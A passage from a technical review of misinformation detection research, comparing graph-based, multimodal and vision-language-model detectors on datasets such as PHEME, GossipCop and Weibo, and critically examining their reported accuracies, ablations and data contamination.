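| GCNFN | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |
| No edges | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |

On GossipCop, four of the five graph networks beat the edge-free network by less than one point. The fifth, GCNFN, beat it by 5.3 points, and their intervals don't overlap. However, GCNFN also feeds text features directly into its final layers, so its advantage may come from the text. On PolitiFact, the intervals are too wide to rank most of the models, and GCN scored below the edge-free network.

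The paper's text and table give different figures for some models. In the text, the edge-free network scores 93.87% on GossipCop and 80.93% on PolitiFact, while GAT scores 95.26% and GraphSAGE 95.54% on GossipCop. GCNFN's figures are the same in both, so its lead over the edge-free network is 5.3 points on GossipCop and 8.4 on PolitiFact in the table, but only 2.2 and 1.8 in the text. Karn and Jensen's statement that the gaps are often within 1–2% fits the text better, at least for the best model.

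They then scrambled one kind of information at a time. Rewiring the edges at random while keeping the node features left accuracy above 90% on GossipCop and well above 70% for most models on PolitiFact. Shuffling the features among all the nodes in a dataset lowered accuracy far more, and GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance on GossipCop.

GCN and GNNCL still reached about 80% there, although their node features no longer contained any information about the story. Karn and Jensen suggest that these two models were detecting the size or density of the graphs, which differs between the classes. The formula for graph convolution shows how GCN could do this. In a star with two reposts, the weights a repost gives to itself and the source add up to 0.91, while with 200 reposts they add up to 0.55. GCN's output can therefore reveal a cascade's size even when the features are meaningless. GAT's and GraphSAGE's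 weights don't shrink this way, because both models take averages.

The real graphs may have too little structure for edges to help. Karn and Jensen report that over 75% of nodes are one hop from the root. They also divide the root's number of edges by the maximum possible, which would give 2/5, or 0.4, for the bridge cascade. The mean is 0.771 for GossipCop but 0.614 for PolitiFact, so the 75% figure does not hold for PolitiFact alone. The graphs may be this shallow partly because of the rules Dou and colleagues used to guess the edges.

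To check that graph networks can use edges at all, Karn and Jensen built synthetic graphs of two classes. In one class nearly every node was linked to every other, and in the other all nodes were linked to a central hub. The results depended on the node features:

- **Informative features:** all models were nearly perfect, including the edge-free one.
- **Informative features, shuffled:** the edge-free network fell to chance, while the graph networks remained fairly stable.
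- **Features with 20% noise:** the graph networks did better than the edge-free one.
- **Random features:** the edge-free network was at chance, and GAT did best.

The synthetic classes are much easier to tell apart than real cascades. Ten fully connected nodes have 45 edges, but a repost tree with ten nodes always has nine. The experiment shows that graph networks can learn from shape when the classes differ greatly in shape, but it doesn't show that the cascades of true and false stories differ that much.

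### Spread data, node features and graph shape

A high score for a graph-based detector can support three separate claims: that data about the spread help, that user or text features on the nodes help, and that the shape of the graph helps.

There is good evidence, on the usual datasets, that data about how a story spread helps classifiers judge whether it is true. Dou and colleagues' classifiers did better with information about who shared a story than with the news text alone, and the Maastricht random forest worked without any text. Karn and Jensen's edge-free network doesn't contradict this, because it still uses spread data, averaging over everyone who shared the story and ignoring only the links between them.

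The evidence for node features is also strong. Shuffling them reduced accuracy far more than rewiring edges did, and Monti and colleagues' ablation had already shown how much user profiles contribute. Dou and colleagues' model also scored fairly high without edges or news text. However, these features may identify an audience or a topic, so they can predict a label without indicating whether the claim is true.

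Support for the third claim is much weaker. Bi-GCN's high scores don't establish it, because the model's nodes contain words and some spread patterns in Twitter16 are tied to the sources of the data. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* provides the most favourable evidence. Its classifiers separated misleading articles from mainstream news using only the structure of Twitter networks. The misleading articles reached fewer people but spread more broadly and deeply, through more tightly connected communities, so larger size cannot explain the difference. But the study compares kinds of outlet, and their audiences may be organised differently regardless of what they share. A false report in a mainstream newspaper would probably spread through the same community as its accurate ones.

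## How are text, images and the propagation graph combined?

Most detectors combine a post's text with either its image or its spread, but some use all three. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe *MFAN* as the first attempt to join text, images and a social graph in one model. Cheung and Lam then built another such model, UMGTN, and Bai and colleagues built VGA. *ISMAF* (Yu, Li and Zhang, 2025) added a step that aligns a post's content with the response to it. *Tracing truth* (Hu, Zhang and Li, 2025) added posting times in a design called the dynamic temporal network (DTN).

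| Model | Nodes | Edges | Where the image enters | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFAN | Posts, comments, users | Posting, commenting, forwarding, plus links between similar nodes | After the graph layers | Alignment, attention, then concatenation |
| UMGTN | Source post, replies | Replies | Next to the caption, before the replies join | Attention |
| VGA | Source post, replies, reposts | Replies and reposts | After the graph layers, except for text found in the image | Attention, plus a similarity loss |
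| ISMAF | Posts, comments, users | Similarity of text | With the caption, before the graph joins | Attention, alignment, then compressed concatenation |
| DTN | News items, posts, users | Replies and authorship, with times | On the news node | Attention |

The graphs in these models mostly represent conversations, and their nodes contain the text of the replies. ISMAF links nodes whenever their embeddings are similar enough, so its graph does not record who replied to whom.

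### UMGTN step by step

Cheung and Lam built UMGTN from three transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of embeddings and updates each one with a weighted sum of the whole sequence. The weights come from the same attention calculation used for the patches of the bridge photo.

UMGTN joins BERT's embeddings of the caption's word fragments and an image encoder's embeddings of the photo's patches into one sequence for the first transformer. If the Harrow Lane caption has 12 fragments and the photo has 196 patches, the sequence has 208 items. The transformer can then use the embeddings of the patches that show the broken span to update the embedding of the word "collapsed", and vice versa.

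The second transformer handles the conversation, with one embedding of 768 numbers for each message. Suppose the bridge post S has three replies. R1 ("Is this real?") and R2 ("I'm on the bridge now and it's fine") answer S, while R3 ("Thanks, I nearly turned back") answers R2. An attention mask allows a message to draw only on messages it shares an edge with and, in this example, on itself:

| | S | R1 | R2 | R3 |
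|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | yes | yes | yes | no |
| R1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| R2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| R3 | no | no | yes | yes |

The mask turns an ordinary transformer into a graph attention network by replacing each forbidden score with minus infinity before the scores become weights. If R2's scores for S, R1, R2 and R3 are 2, 1, 3 and 2, its weights without a mask are 0.20, 0.07, 0.53 and 0.20. With a mask that blocks R1, they are 0.21, 0, 0.58 and 0.21.

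The third transformer receives the outputs of the other two, 212 items in this example. It has no reply mask, so the photo's broken span can interact with "it's fine". A classification layer then computes the probability of a rumour from the first output item.

### Posts with no image or no replies

UMGTN also uses masking to handle missing parts. If a post has no photo, the model masks the photo's positions and spreads attention over the remaining items. If nobody has replied yet, the conversation graph is a single node.

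Masking lets the network run on an incomplete post, but a network that always had replies in training may do badly without them. Cheung and Lam therefore trained UMGTN to classify each post from its text and image, from its text and replies, and from all three. The total loss is the sum of the three cross-entropies. If the three predictions gave a post labelled rumour probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 of being a rumour, the loss would be 0.51 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.84. The network can lower the first term only by making better use of the text and image.

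The table shows accuracy before and after they added this multitask training:

| Dataset | Text and image | Text and replies | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo-16 | 80.6% → 90.7% | 95.2% → 97.0% | 96.0% → 97.1% |
| Weibo-17 | 92.6% → 93.7% | 93.8% → 94.7% | 95.0% → 95.5% |
| PHEME | 86.0% → 87.8% | 87.2% → 87.8% | 87.4% → 88.1% |
| MediaEval Twitter | 80.8% → 83.3% | 82.1% → 82.9% | 80.8% → 84.2% |

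Multitask training improved accuracy most, by 10 points, on Weibo-16 posts without their replies. Accuracy on these posts was still 6.4 points lower than with replies, but it is a fairer guide to how the model would judge a new post. The training also helped when the input was complete. Cheung and Lam suggest that the artificially incomplete posts acted as extra training data, since many real posts lack an image or replies.

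These tests either remove all replies or keep them all, so they don't show how well UMGTN would work ten minutes after a post appears, when it might have two or three replies.

### What the modules contribute

Cheung and Lam also removed UMGTN's modules one at a time. The reply counts below are averages, and PHEME's comes from the nine-event version:

| | Weibo-16 | Weibo-17 | PHEME | MediaEval Twitter |
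|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies per post | 600 | 28 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Full model | 97.1% | 95.5% | 88.1% | 84.2% |
| Without text-image module | 97.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% | 83.4% |
| Without graph module | 88.8% | 92.7% | 87.9% | 84.1% |

On Weibo-16, the graph module adds 8.3 points and the text-image module adds nothing. Both help on Weibo-17, where the model classifies about 27 fewer of the 1,905 test posts correctly without the text-image module and about 53 fewer without the graph module. On the MediaEval set, where most conversations have only one node, the graph module adds 0.06 points. Cheung and Lam's statement that using all the modules improves scores by 2% to 4% is therefore too general.

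The source text is also a node in the graph, so the version without the text-image module still has the caption. The Weibo-16 result therefore means that the image added nothing once the model had the caption and hundreds of replies. Removing the graph module seems to remove the replies' text as well as the edges. That text can be very informative. For example, one user wrote under a Weibo picture of a leaning tower in Xiamen that it "must be Photoshop". Cheung and Lam did not test a version that kept the replies but ignored who answered whom, so the 8.3 points aren't evidence that the shape of the conversation helps detection.

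Their ablation also includes a version without the final transformer, but its results are hard to interpret. On three of the four datasets, its scores are almost identical to those for text and image alone. The results are probably for a model that doesn't use replies, in which case they don't test the final fusion step.

All these PHEME figures come from a random split. When Cheung and Lam tested the full model on events absent from training, its accuracy fell to 78.0%.

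### Should content and response agree?

The other models address cases where a post's content and the response to it give conflicting evidence about whether the post is fake, which UMGTN leaves to its attention layers.

MFAN, by Zheng and colleagues, treats the content and propagation graph as two views of the same post and brings their representations closer together. The graph covers many posts, so a user who comments on two posts connects them. Because collected data often lack links, MFAN adds an edge between any two nodes whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.

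MFAN also changes graph attention to give more influence to neighbours with strongly negative scores. Suppose a node's scores for four neighbours are 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.9. Ordinary attention turns these into weights of 0.43, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.09, so the last neighbour has little influence, although its strongly negative score may come from a comment that contradicts the post. MFAN repeats the calculation with the signs reversed, giving weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.51. It then negates the second weighted sum and keeps it alongside the first.

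MFAN processes the photo with a separate image encoder and uses attention to add information from the photo to the text embedding. Its alignment loss is the squared distance between this combined text embedding and the post's graph embedding. MFAN then applies attention between each pair of modalities to produce six embeddings, which it concatenates and classifies.

For each post, ISMAF pulls the combined text-image embedding towards that post's graph embedding and pushes it away from those of other posts. It also trains one classifier on the content and another on the graph, with a penalty when their predictions differ. Finally, it compresses the concatenated embeddings from 900 numbers to 300 and trains a decoder to rebuild the original 900, so that little information is lost.

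Yu and colleagues report average accuracies over five runs of 91.0% on 2,018 PHEME posts and 93.4% on 1,467 Weibo posts, where always answering "non-rumour" would score 71% and 60%. They list MFAN at 88.7% and 89.0%. Removing both the alignment and the penalty for disagreement lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on PHEME and 2.6 on Weibo. These drops are surprising given the paper's motivation, which is that content and social signals can conflict, as when a convincing story comes from an account known for misinformation. Training the two classifiers to agree could make that conflict less useful as a warning sign.

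VGA is based on the opposite assumption. Its similarity loss has the same form as SAFE's but compares the image with the whole conversation, favouring low similarity for false rumours and high similarity for other posts. Removing this loss lowered VGA's scores by 1.7 to 2.1 points on its three datasets. Bai and colleagues also tried a loss that, like MFAN's, pulls the two embeddings together whatever the post's label. This version scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than VGA with no similarity loss, but 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than the original.

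### VGA's results

VGA processes text as part of the propagation graph, not in a separate branch. The caption is the root node of a graph of replies and reposts, which the model processes with graph convolution. Software also reads any words in the image and adds them to the caption, which helps when the caption is as uninformative as "The latest news about the MH370!!!". Two encoders process the image, one for its content and one for a noise-filtered copy that may show tampering. Attention then combines the image and graph features.

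Bai and colleagues tested VGA on two Weibo datasets and their own version of Ma and colleagues' Twitter data:

| | WeiboCED | DRWeiboMM | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 59.8% | 58.4% | 57.2% |
| Bi-GCN | 88.6% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MFAN | 89.0% | 84.9% | 80.2% |
| VGA | 95.2% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| VGA without tampering features | 93.9% | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| VGA without text from images | 93.9% | 87.7% | 84.6% |
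| VGA without random zeros | 92.1% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| VGA with concatenation | 94.6% | 87.7% | 84.3% |

"Random zeros" means that VGA sets some node features to zero during training to discourage memorisation. This technique doesn't involve images, but removing it lowered performance more than removing either image feature in the table. Replacing attention with concatenation lowered performance by only 0.6 to 1.6 points.

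VGA's lead over MFAN on WeiboCED is hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues list the same scores for MFAN and four other models as Yu and colleagues do, so both papers probably copied them from the same source. The version of the dataset that Zheng and colleagues used has 4,534 comments on 1,467 posts, or about three per post, while Bai and colleagues used an average of 397 posts per claim. VGA may have scored higher largely because it had far more of each conversation.

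Bi-GCN, which uses no images, is a better comparison, and VGA beats it by 6.5, 5.8 and 2.9 points. The Twitter margin is about 16 of 554 claims, which is a small number for ranking two models. The models also differ in their graph layers and training, so the margins don't isolate the effect of images. Bai and colleagues did not test VGA with all image features removed, or with the edges deleted but the replies kept. They describe only training and validation sets and stopped training early, so the scores may be slightly optimistic if they used the same posts to decide when to stop and to measure performance.

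### Adding time

DTN attaches a time to every node and edge and gives more weight to neighbours that appeared soon after the news item. With time in minutes, the printed formula would give replies posted 4, 9 and 11 minutes after the bridge post weights of 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18. DTN also uses entropy to measure how evenly posts are spread over time. For four posts, the entropy is 0 if they all fall in the same half-hour and 1.39 if each falls in a different one.

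Hu and colleagues report accuracies of 93.8% on PHEME and 99.3% on GossipCop, the best of five runs. Some of the accompanying figures cannot be right. For true news on PHEME, the paper lists a precision of 0.967, a recall of 0.964 and an F1 of 0.936, but F1 always lies between precision and recall.

The role of images in DTN is even less clear. Hu and colleagues extract image features, but their printed formula for the combined news node averages the title and the content, with the content listed twice. The third term was perhaps meant to be the image. Their discussion describes the model as combining text, social networks and time. In the ablation, they report only the gains from adding the graph and time modules to an unspecified base model, and they never test the effect of removing the image. DTN is therefore weak evidence for combining all three modalities, although it has the highest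 accuracy of the five models.

### Rebuilding a missing part

*TriSPrompt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles posts whose text, image or comments are missing, in training as well as in testing. If a post has no image, the model averages the embeddings of its text and comments, adds a learned vector specific to images, and decodes the result into a substitute image embedding. It then attaches a marker so that later layers can distinguish the substitute from the embedding of a real image.

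The model has no real image to compare the substitute with, so during training it rebuilds the text from the comments and the comments from the text, and learns from its errors. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy gain of over 13% compared with earlier methods on three datasets.

A substitute image fills a gap in the network's input without adding new evidence. One built from the Harrow Lane caption and its replies would fit them, whatever the real photo showed. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Towards Robust and Realible Multimodal Misinformation Recognition with Incomplete Modality* that reconstruction assumes the modalities match, when misinformation often shows up as a mismatch between them. The marker for a missing image also carries a risk. In GossipCop, most fake stories lack an image and nearly all real ones have one, so the marker would almost reveal the label.

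MMLNet, a model by Zhou and colleagues, makes separate predictions from the text, the image and the two together, and learns how much weight to give each. It does not reconstruct missing content or use a propagation graph. Zhou and colleagues tested it by removing random words and image patches, so that each modality was only partly missing. With half of each removed, MMLNet's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.6% on Weibo and from 87.8% to 82.0% on PHEME. The accuracy of MIMoE-FND, the mixture of experts that chooses a fusion network for each post, fell further, from 92.5% to 84.4% on Weibo and from 85.6% to 73.3% on PHEME.

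The paper also tests posts missing mostly words and posts missing mostly image patches, but its table and text disagree about which results belong to which. The training and test posts had the same proportion of content missing, which makes the task easier than coping with an unexpected loss. Real posts are also more likely to be missing the whole image, or replies that haven't arrived yet, than random words.

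### When a third modality helps

UMGTN provides the clearest evidence because Cheung and Lam tested the same design with different inputs. The table below compares the full model with its best version that lacked replies and its best version that lacked images, taking whichever score was higher from their two sets of experiments:

| Dataset | Gain from adding replies | Gain from adding images |
|---|---|---|
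| Weibo-16 | 6.4 points | 0.0 |
| Weibo-17 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| PHEME | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MediaEval Twitter | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Adding replies to text and images clearly helps when posts have long conversations, as on Weibo-16. The gain on Weibo-17 is smaller but still amounts to about 33 more test posts classified correctly. The evidence for adding images to text and replies is weaker. Images add about 14 correctly classified posts on Weibo-17 and about three on PHEME, and Cheung and Lam don't report how much scores varied between training runs.

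Images could matter more before the replies arrive. Testing this would require cutting each conversation off at several early points and comparing the model with and without images at each one.

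## What can large vision-language models add, and what do AI-generated posts change?

A vision-language model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, is a large pretrained model that accepts images and text and answers in text. Pretraining gives it information about people, places and past events that is mostly missing from a detector trained on a few thousand labelled posts. It can also read a screenshot and work with a search engine. It might therefore supply evidence from outside the post, which most of the detectors described so far lack.

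### Asking, tuning and searching

The simplest method is to show the model a post and ask whether it is fake. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model gets no labelled examples. The model's answers can change from one run to the next, so Kheddache and Lalonde (2025), in *Effectiveness of Large Multimodal Models in Detecting Disinformation*, ran GPT-4o repeatedly to measure this variation.

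Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled posts. Changing every weight takes a lot of computation, so Ai and colleagues list low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as one option. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. Two matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A fine-tuned model can still learn quirks of its training dataset, as any trained detector can.

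A vision-language model can also provide input to a smaller classifier. It generates a written rationale, for example that the road signs in the Harrow Lane photo are in a foreign language, and an encoder turns this into an embedding. The classifier combines it with the embeddings of the text and image, and learns from labelled posts how much weight to give it. The weighting matters because the model can generate a fluent rationale for a wrong verdict.

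The fourth method is to give the model search results. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *XFacta*, tested it on posts from X dated January 2024 to April 2025, half of them true and half false. The accuracies on 240 development posts were:

| Evidence | GPT-4o, all posts | GPT-4o, true posts | GPT-4o, false posts | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% | 71.7% | 60.8% |
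| Web pages found with the post's text | 87.1% | 97.5% | 76.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% |
| Web pages found with the post's image | 77.9% | 70.0% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 55.7% |

Without search, GPT-4o labeled about half of the true posts fake, so its 90.8% accuracy on false posts partly reflects a general tendency to label posts fake. Searching for the text corrected most of those mistakes but introduced others. On false posts with an out-of-context image, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 77.1%. The search can confirm that the event happened without providing any information about the photo, and the model then labels the post true. For the bridge post, a reverse image search would be more useful.

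Qwen-VL-7B, the smallest of the three models, did worse with five of the eight types of evidence that Xiao and colleagues tried, although they write that every type improved accuracy.

### GLPN-LLM: spreading labels between similar posts

*Synergizing LLMs with Global Label Propagation for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (Hu, Hu and Zhang, 2025) combines GPT-4o with a trained graph network in a system called GLPN-LLM. A propagation graph shows how one story spread, whereas GLPN-LLM puts a whole dataset into one graph, where each post is a node and edges connect posts with similar content. The system needs no reposts, replies or follow lists, but it needs other posts for comparison.

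CLIP encodes each post's text and image. The system links two posts if the cosine similarity is above 0.95 between their texts, their images, their combined embeddings, or one post's text and the other's image. CLIP similarities between a caption and a picture are rarely near that high, so most links probably join posts with nearly identical texts or images.

GPT-4o next gives every test post a provisional label and a confidence score, and the system keeps the most confident 5% of these labels. Each node's features are its CLIP embedding plus two numbers for its label, which are (1, 0) for fake, (0, 1) for real and (0, 0) for no label. Training posts have their true labels. A graph convolution then passes content and labels along the edges.

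Suppose an unlabelled bridge post has three neighbours, each linked only to the bridge post and to itself. One is a training post labelled fake, one is a training post labelled real, and the third is an unlabelled test post. The graph convolution described earlier gives each neighbour a weight of 1/√(4 × 2) = 0.35, so the bridge post's label numbers are 0.35 for fake and 0.35 for real. If GPT-4o confidently labels the third neighbour fake, the number for fake rises to 0.71 and the number for real stays at 0.35.

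During training, the network could copy a post's label from the post's own features. To prevent this, the system hides the labels of a random half of the nodes in each round and computes the loss only on those nodes.

Adding GPT-4o's labels raised accuracy from 85.5% to 88.8% on the MediaEval Twitter set, from 85.6% to 86.5% on PHEME and from 85.1% to 86.7% on Weibo-17. The PHEME gain amounts to about five more of the 608 test posts classified correctly, and the full system's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over five training runs. Hu and colleagues chose the 5% cut-off by comparing results averaged over the three datasets. They list only training and test sets, so they may have tuned the cut-off on the test posts.

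The confidence scores are also questionable. In one published example, GPT-4o labels "NASA discovers alien life on Mars" false with a confidence of only 30%, as if the number measured how likely the claim was to be true. If it often answered this way, the most confident 5% would mostly be posts labelled real.

Spreading labels works best when a test post has near copies in the training data, as the eighty invented Harrow Lane posts would under a random split. It helps much less with the first post about a new event.

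### Trained detectors against general models

The comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 have opposite results. *RAEGNet* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models given search results, while Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o without search. In the table, HMCAN, MRML and HAMMER are trained detectors for text and images.

| Source | Test data | General model | Trained detector | Detector trained on the same dataset? |
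|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | MediaEval Twitter | GPT-4o: 75.4% | HMCAN: 83.9% | Yes |
| | PHEME | GPT-4o: 74.4% | HMCAN: 86.4% | Yes |
| | Weibo-17 | GPT-4o: 80.9% | HMCAN: 86.8% | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Weibo21, 4,493 posts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B with search: 74.2% | MRML: 90.3% | Yes |
| | Fakeddit, 5,919 posts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B with search: 73.8% | MRML: 86.0% | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | XFacta, 2,160 posts | GPT-4o with search: 88.8% | HAMMER: 57.2% | No |

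The last column probably explains much of the reversal. A detector trained on part of a dataset can learn that dataset's topics, sources and labelling habits, which a general model has not seen in labelled form. The four trained detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested on XFacta had not been trained on any of it, and they scored between 51.7% and 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%. One of them, Sniffer, is a fine-tuned vision-language model.

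Neither side of the comparison is entirely fair. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text and told it to label anything ambiguous or unverifiable as false. The models that Shen and colleagues tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Size made a large difference on XFacta, where a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters reached 81.0% and its 7-billion version reached 65.0%.

XFacta takes all its true posts from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. Other outlets often cover the same stories, so a search can easily confirm them. The dataset has no accurate posts from bystanders, such as someone at a bridge collapse, which would be harder to confirm.

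Two other studies asked GPT-4o directly whether news was fake. In *MRAFnd* (2026), it scored between 67.3% and 78.4% on three datasets. The paper also presents a retrieval system that reached 86.3% on Weibo21 without training on labelled posts. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) reports 74.5% for GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items from early 2025, and 83.9% for a system that judges items through a structured debate. The GPT-4o results are fairly consistent, but the model dates from 2024, so they may understate what newer models can do.

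### Stories the model already knows

Articles debunking PHEME's false rumours have been online for years. The web text used to pretrain a model may therefore include the story, the fact-check or the dataset itself. With this overlap, which researchers call contamination, the model's score would partly measure memory, which doesn't help with new stories.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tested how closely six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.0-Pro, could reproduce the evidence in human fact-checks from memory. They collected 901 claims published in the last quarter of 2025 and had each model write a fact-check of each claim without looking anything up. Software then extracted the pieces of evidence from the model's and the human's fact-checks, paired them one to one, and averaged the similarity scores over all the human evidence. If the human article had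 four pieces of evidence and their matches scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the average would be 0.70. The researchers set the threshold at 0.6 for two of their similarity measures and at 0.25 for a stricter one based on wording.

The share of claims that exceeded the thresholds on all three measures ranged from 17.1% for GPT-5.2 to 29.3% for Qwen3.5-122B. A recent publication date therefore doesn't guarantee that a test is uncontaminated. One claim from December 2025 was that an English town had cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a Senate run for 2028. A model can reject this claim without having seen it, because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

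He and colleagues then used each model in a fact-checking system with web search. Gemini-3.0-Pro was right on 71.4% of the claims its training seemed to have covered and 60.9% of the others. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 61.0% and 52.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups of claims came from the same sources and months, so a change in the news is unlikely to explain the differences.

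The strictest test used the 154 claims that no model seemed to know by any measure. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro F1, at 55.9%. No model's accuracy exceeded 63.6%, while always answering "refuted" would have scored 68.2%. The task had a third answer, "not enough evidence", so these figures are not comparable with the two-class results above. They are still a reason not to assume that a recent model with a search engine can settle new claims.

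Contamination does not guarantee a high score either. *DCR* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5 had seen material related to LIAR2, a text-only dataset with six classes. Yet the best models reached only about 45–50% on LIAR2, even after deliberate training on the test data. GPT-4o's training data probably also covered many of the stories in PHEME and Weibo-17, but it still performed worse than detectors trained on those datasets. Prior knowledge is also useful in practice when an old rumour resurfaces.

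### Searches that return the verdict

Retrieval can leak the answer even if the model has memorised nothing. A search for a debunked post often returns the debunking article, and the model then only has to copy its conclusion. This is useful when someone wants to know whether an old story is true, but success of this kind is weak evidence of how the system would handle a story that nobody has checked. Xiao and colleagues excluded the sites they had used to build XFacta, but another fact-checker's article could still have appeared in the results.

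RAEGNet, the detector Shen and colleagues built, uses a stricter procedure. It searches for the full text of a post and keeps up to ten results, separating pages published before the post from later ones. A filter removes fact-checking pages, copies of the post and anything that states a verdict. Qwen2.5-VL then checks for less obvious verdicts. On SSS, their dataset of 7,997 items from six older collections, this process removed 70% of the later pages and 54% of the earlier ones.

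Qwen2.5-VL also scores how far each remaining page supports the post, from 0 for a direct contradiction to 1 for strong support. The post and its pages become the nodes of a small graph, whose edges show whether a page supports or contradicts the post and whether two pages agree. A trained graph attention network then weighs the language model's judgements and makes the final decision.

| Evidence available to RAEGNet | Weibo21 | Fakeddit | SSS |
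|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.6% | 81.6% |
| Pages from before the post | 92.8% | 91.1% | 83.7% |
| Pages from before and after | 93.1% | 91.9% | 84.3% |

Filtered evidence adds 2.4 to 3.3 points in total, mostly from pages that existed before the post. Some of the total gain may come from the amount of evidence rather than its content, because true stories in SSS had many more pages than false ones. But a true report of a bridge collapse, posted within minutes of the event, would have no evidence pages yet.

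RAEGNet also learns from five annotators' ratings to estimate how harmful a story would be if it were false. Without this part, its recall on high-harm fake posts in Weibo21 fell from 97.4% to 91.9%.

### "AI-generated" and "false" are different labels

A detector of AI-generated content can't reliably identify false news, because a newspaper can use a language model to summarise an accurate report and people can spread lies with unaltered photos. Even a perfect detector would miss the bridge post, which is false but contains nothing generated. In XFacta's development set, the published percentages imply that only about 29 of the 120 false posts contain generated or manipulated pictures.

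Most datasets record only whether a post is true. Weibo26, which *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* introduced in September 2026, also records whether its text or image came from a generative model. Its 15,154 posts fall into six types:

| | Nothing generated | Generated text, existing photo | Generated image, existing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | Ordinary accurate news | Accurate text written from a real news photo | Picture that fits a true story |
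| **False** | Ordinary fake news | Text with a wrong place, date, number or other fact, written from a real news photo | Picture that illustrates a false story |

The dataset has 9,473 true posts and 5,681 false ones. Of these 15,154 posts, 9,571 contain generated content. The researchers used two text models and six image models, and kept a generated post only if three reviewers agreed that it met the conditions for its type. They left out the original of each generated post so that a detector cannot match the two. No post has both generated text and a generated image, although someone inventing a story could easily produce both.

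### GAHR and its ablation

The detector that accompanies Weibo26 is called GAHR. It first makes a global judgement from the cross-attention between text and image described earlier. It then gathers more detailed evidence from parts of the text, parts of the image and the match between them, and uses it to correct the first judgement:

final score = global score + gate × local correction

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each post. If the bridge post has a global score of 0.4, its probability of being fake is 0.60. Multiplying a correction of 1.7 by a gate of 0.7 and adding the result to the score raises it to 1.59 and the probability to 0.83.

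A separate branch of the network can predict whether the text and the image are AI-generated. Its errors are added to the training loss as a second term, so the network learns to detect generated content and judge whether a post is true at the same time. Training with these extra labels improved accuracy on all six types of post. Part of that gain may come from how the researchers built the dataset, since the labels indicate which procedure produced a post.

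The ablation removed one part of GAHR at a time:

| Version | Weibo21 | Weibo26 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| Without images | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Without text | 85.8% | 64.1% |
| Without global judgement | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Without local correction | 90.1% | 89.7% |

Using only images, GAHR reaches 85.8% accuracy on Weibo21, but on Weibo26 it barely beats labeling every post "real", which would score 62.5% on the whole dataset. This is partly because photos from real news accompany both true and false generated texts in Weibo26, and generated pictures accompany both true and false stories, so the image alone often gives little indication of the label. Adding images to text still improves accuracy on Weibo26, but only by 2.2 points.

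The Weibo26 results are inconsistent in one respect. The full model's precision and recall imply that about 46% of the test posts were fake, while the results for the versions without text or without images imply 38–39%, although the test set should be the same. This hardly affects the accuracy of 91.0%, because recall is nearly equal for fake and real posts, but the reported precision of 89.5% for fake posts is probably a few points too high.

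Versions of GAHR trained to detect AI-generated content instead of fake news identified generated images with 99.4% accuracy and generated text with 82.1%. The training and test sets covered different events but included images from the same six models, so images from a new model could be harder to recognise. People can also mislead a detector by altering a post's content or the engagement around it.

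Two of GAHR's mistakes show why recognising generated content isn't enough to determine whether a story is true. It classified an accurate, AI-written report about stolen taps in Japan as fake. It also classified a false story as real. That story claimed that a ceramics and glass museum in Zibo had officially authorised a popular tourist spot, and it came with a generated picture that matched the text.

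## How accurate are the detectors reported to be, and can the figures be compared?

Most published accuracies for classifying news as fake or real fall between about 75% and 97%. The tests behind them use different stories, proportions of fake news, and splits between training and test data, so a gap of several points between two papers may have little to do with the detectors. The most useful figures come from researchers who ran several detectors on the same data themselves.

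In 2026, *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* tested nine text-and-image detectors on six datasets. Each detector was trained five times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training posts. Xia and Jia (2026) made a similar comparison of detectors that use propagation graphs in *RumorGuard*. They tested their own model, which learns which replies matter most, against up to eight others on the same random folds.

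The table gives the highest accuracy from each comparison and, where the competing detectors were run on the same test, the lowest. The baseline is the share of the most common class in the whole dataset, except for the MediaEval set.

| Dataset | Best model, year | Inputs | Accuracy | Lowest in same test | Majority baseline | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | GAHR, 2026 | Text, image | 86.0% | 77.4% | 66% | By event |
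| GossipCop, articles | NSLM, 2024 | Text, image | 83.7% | 74.6% | 76% | Official or by event group |
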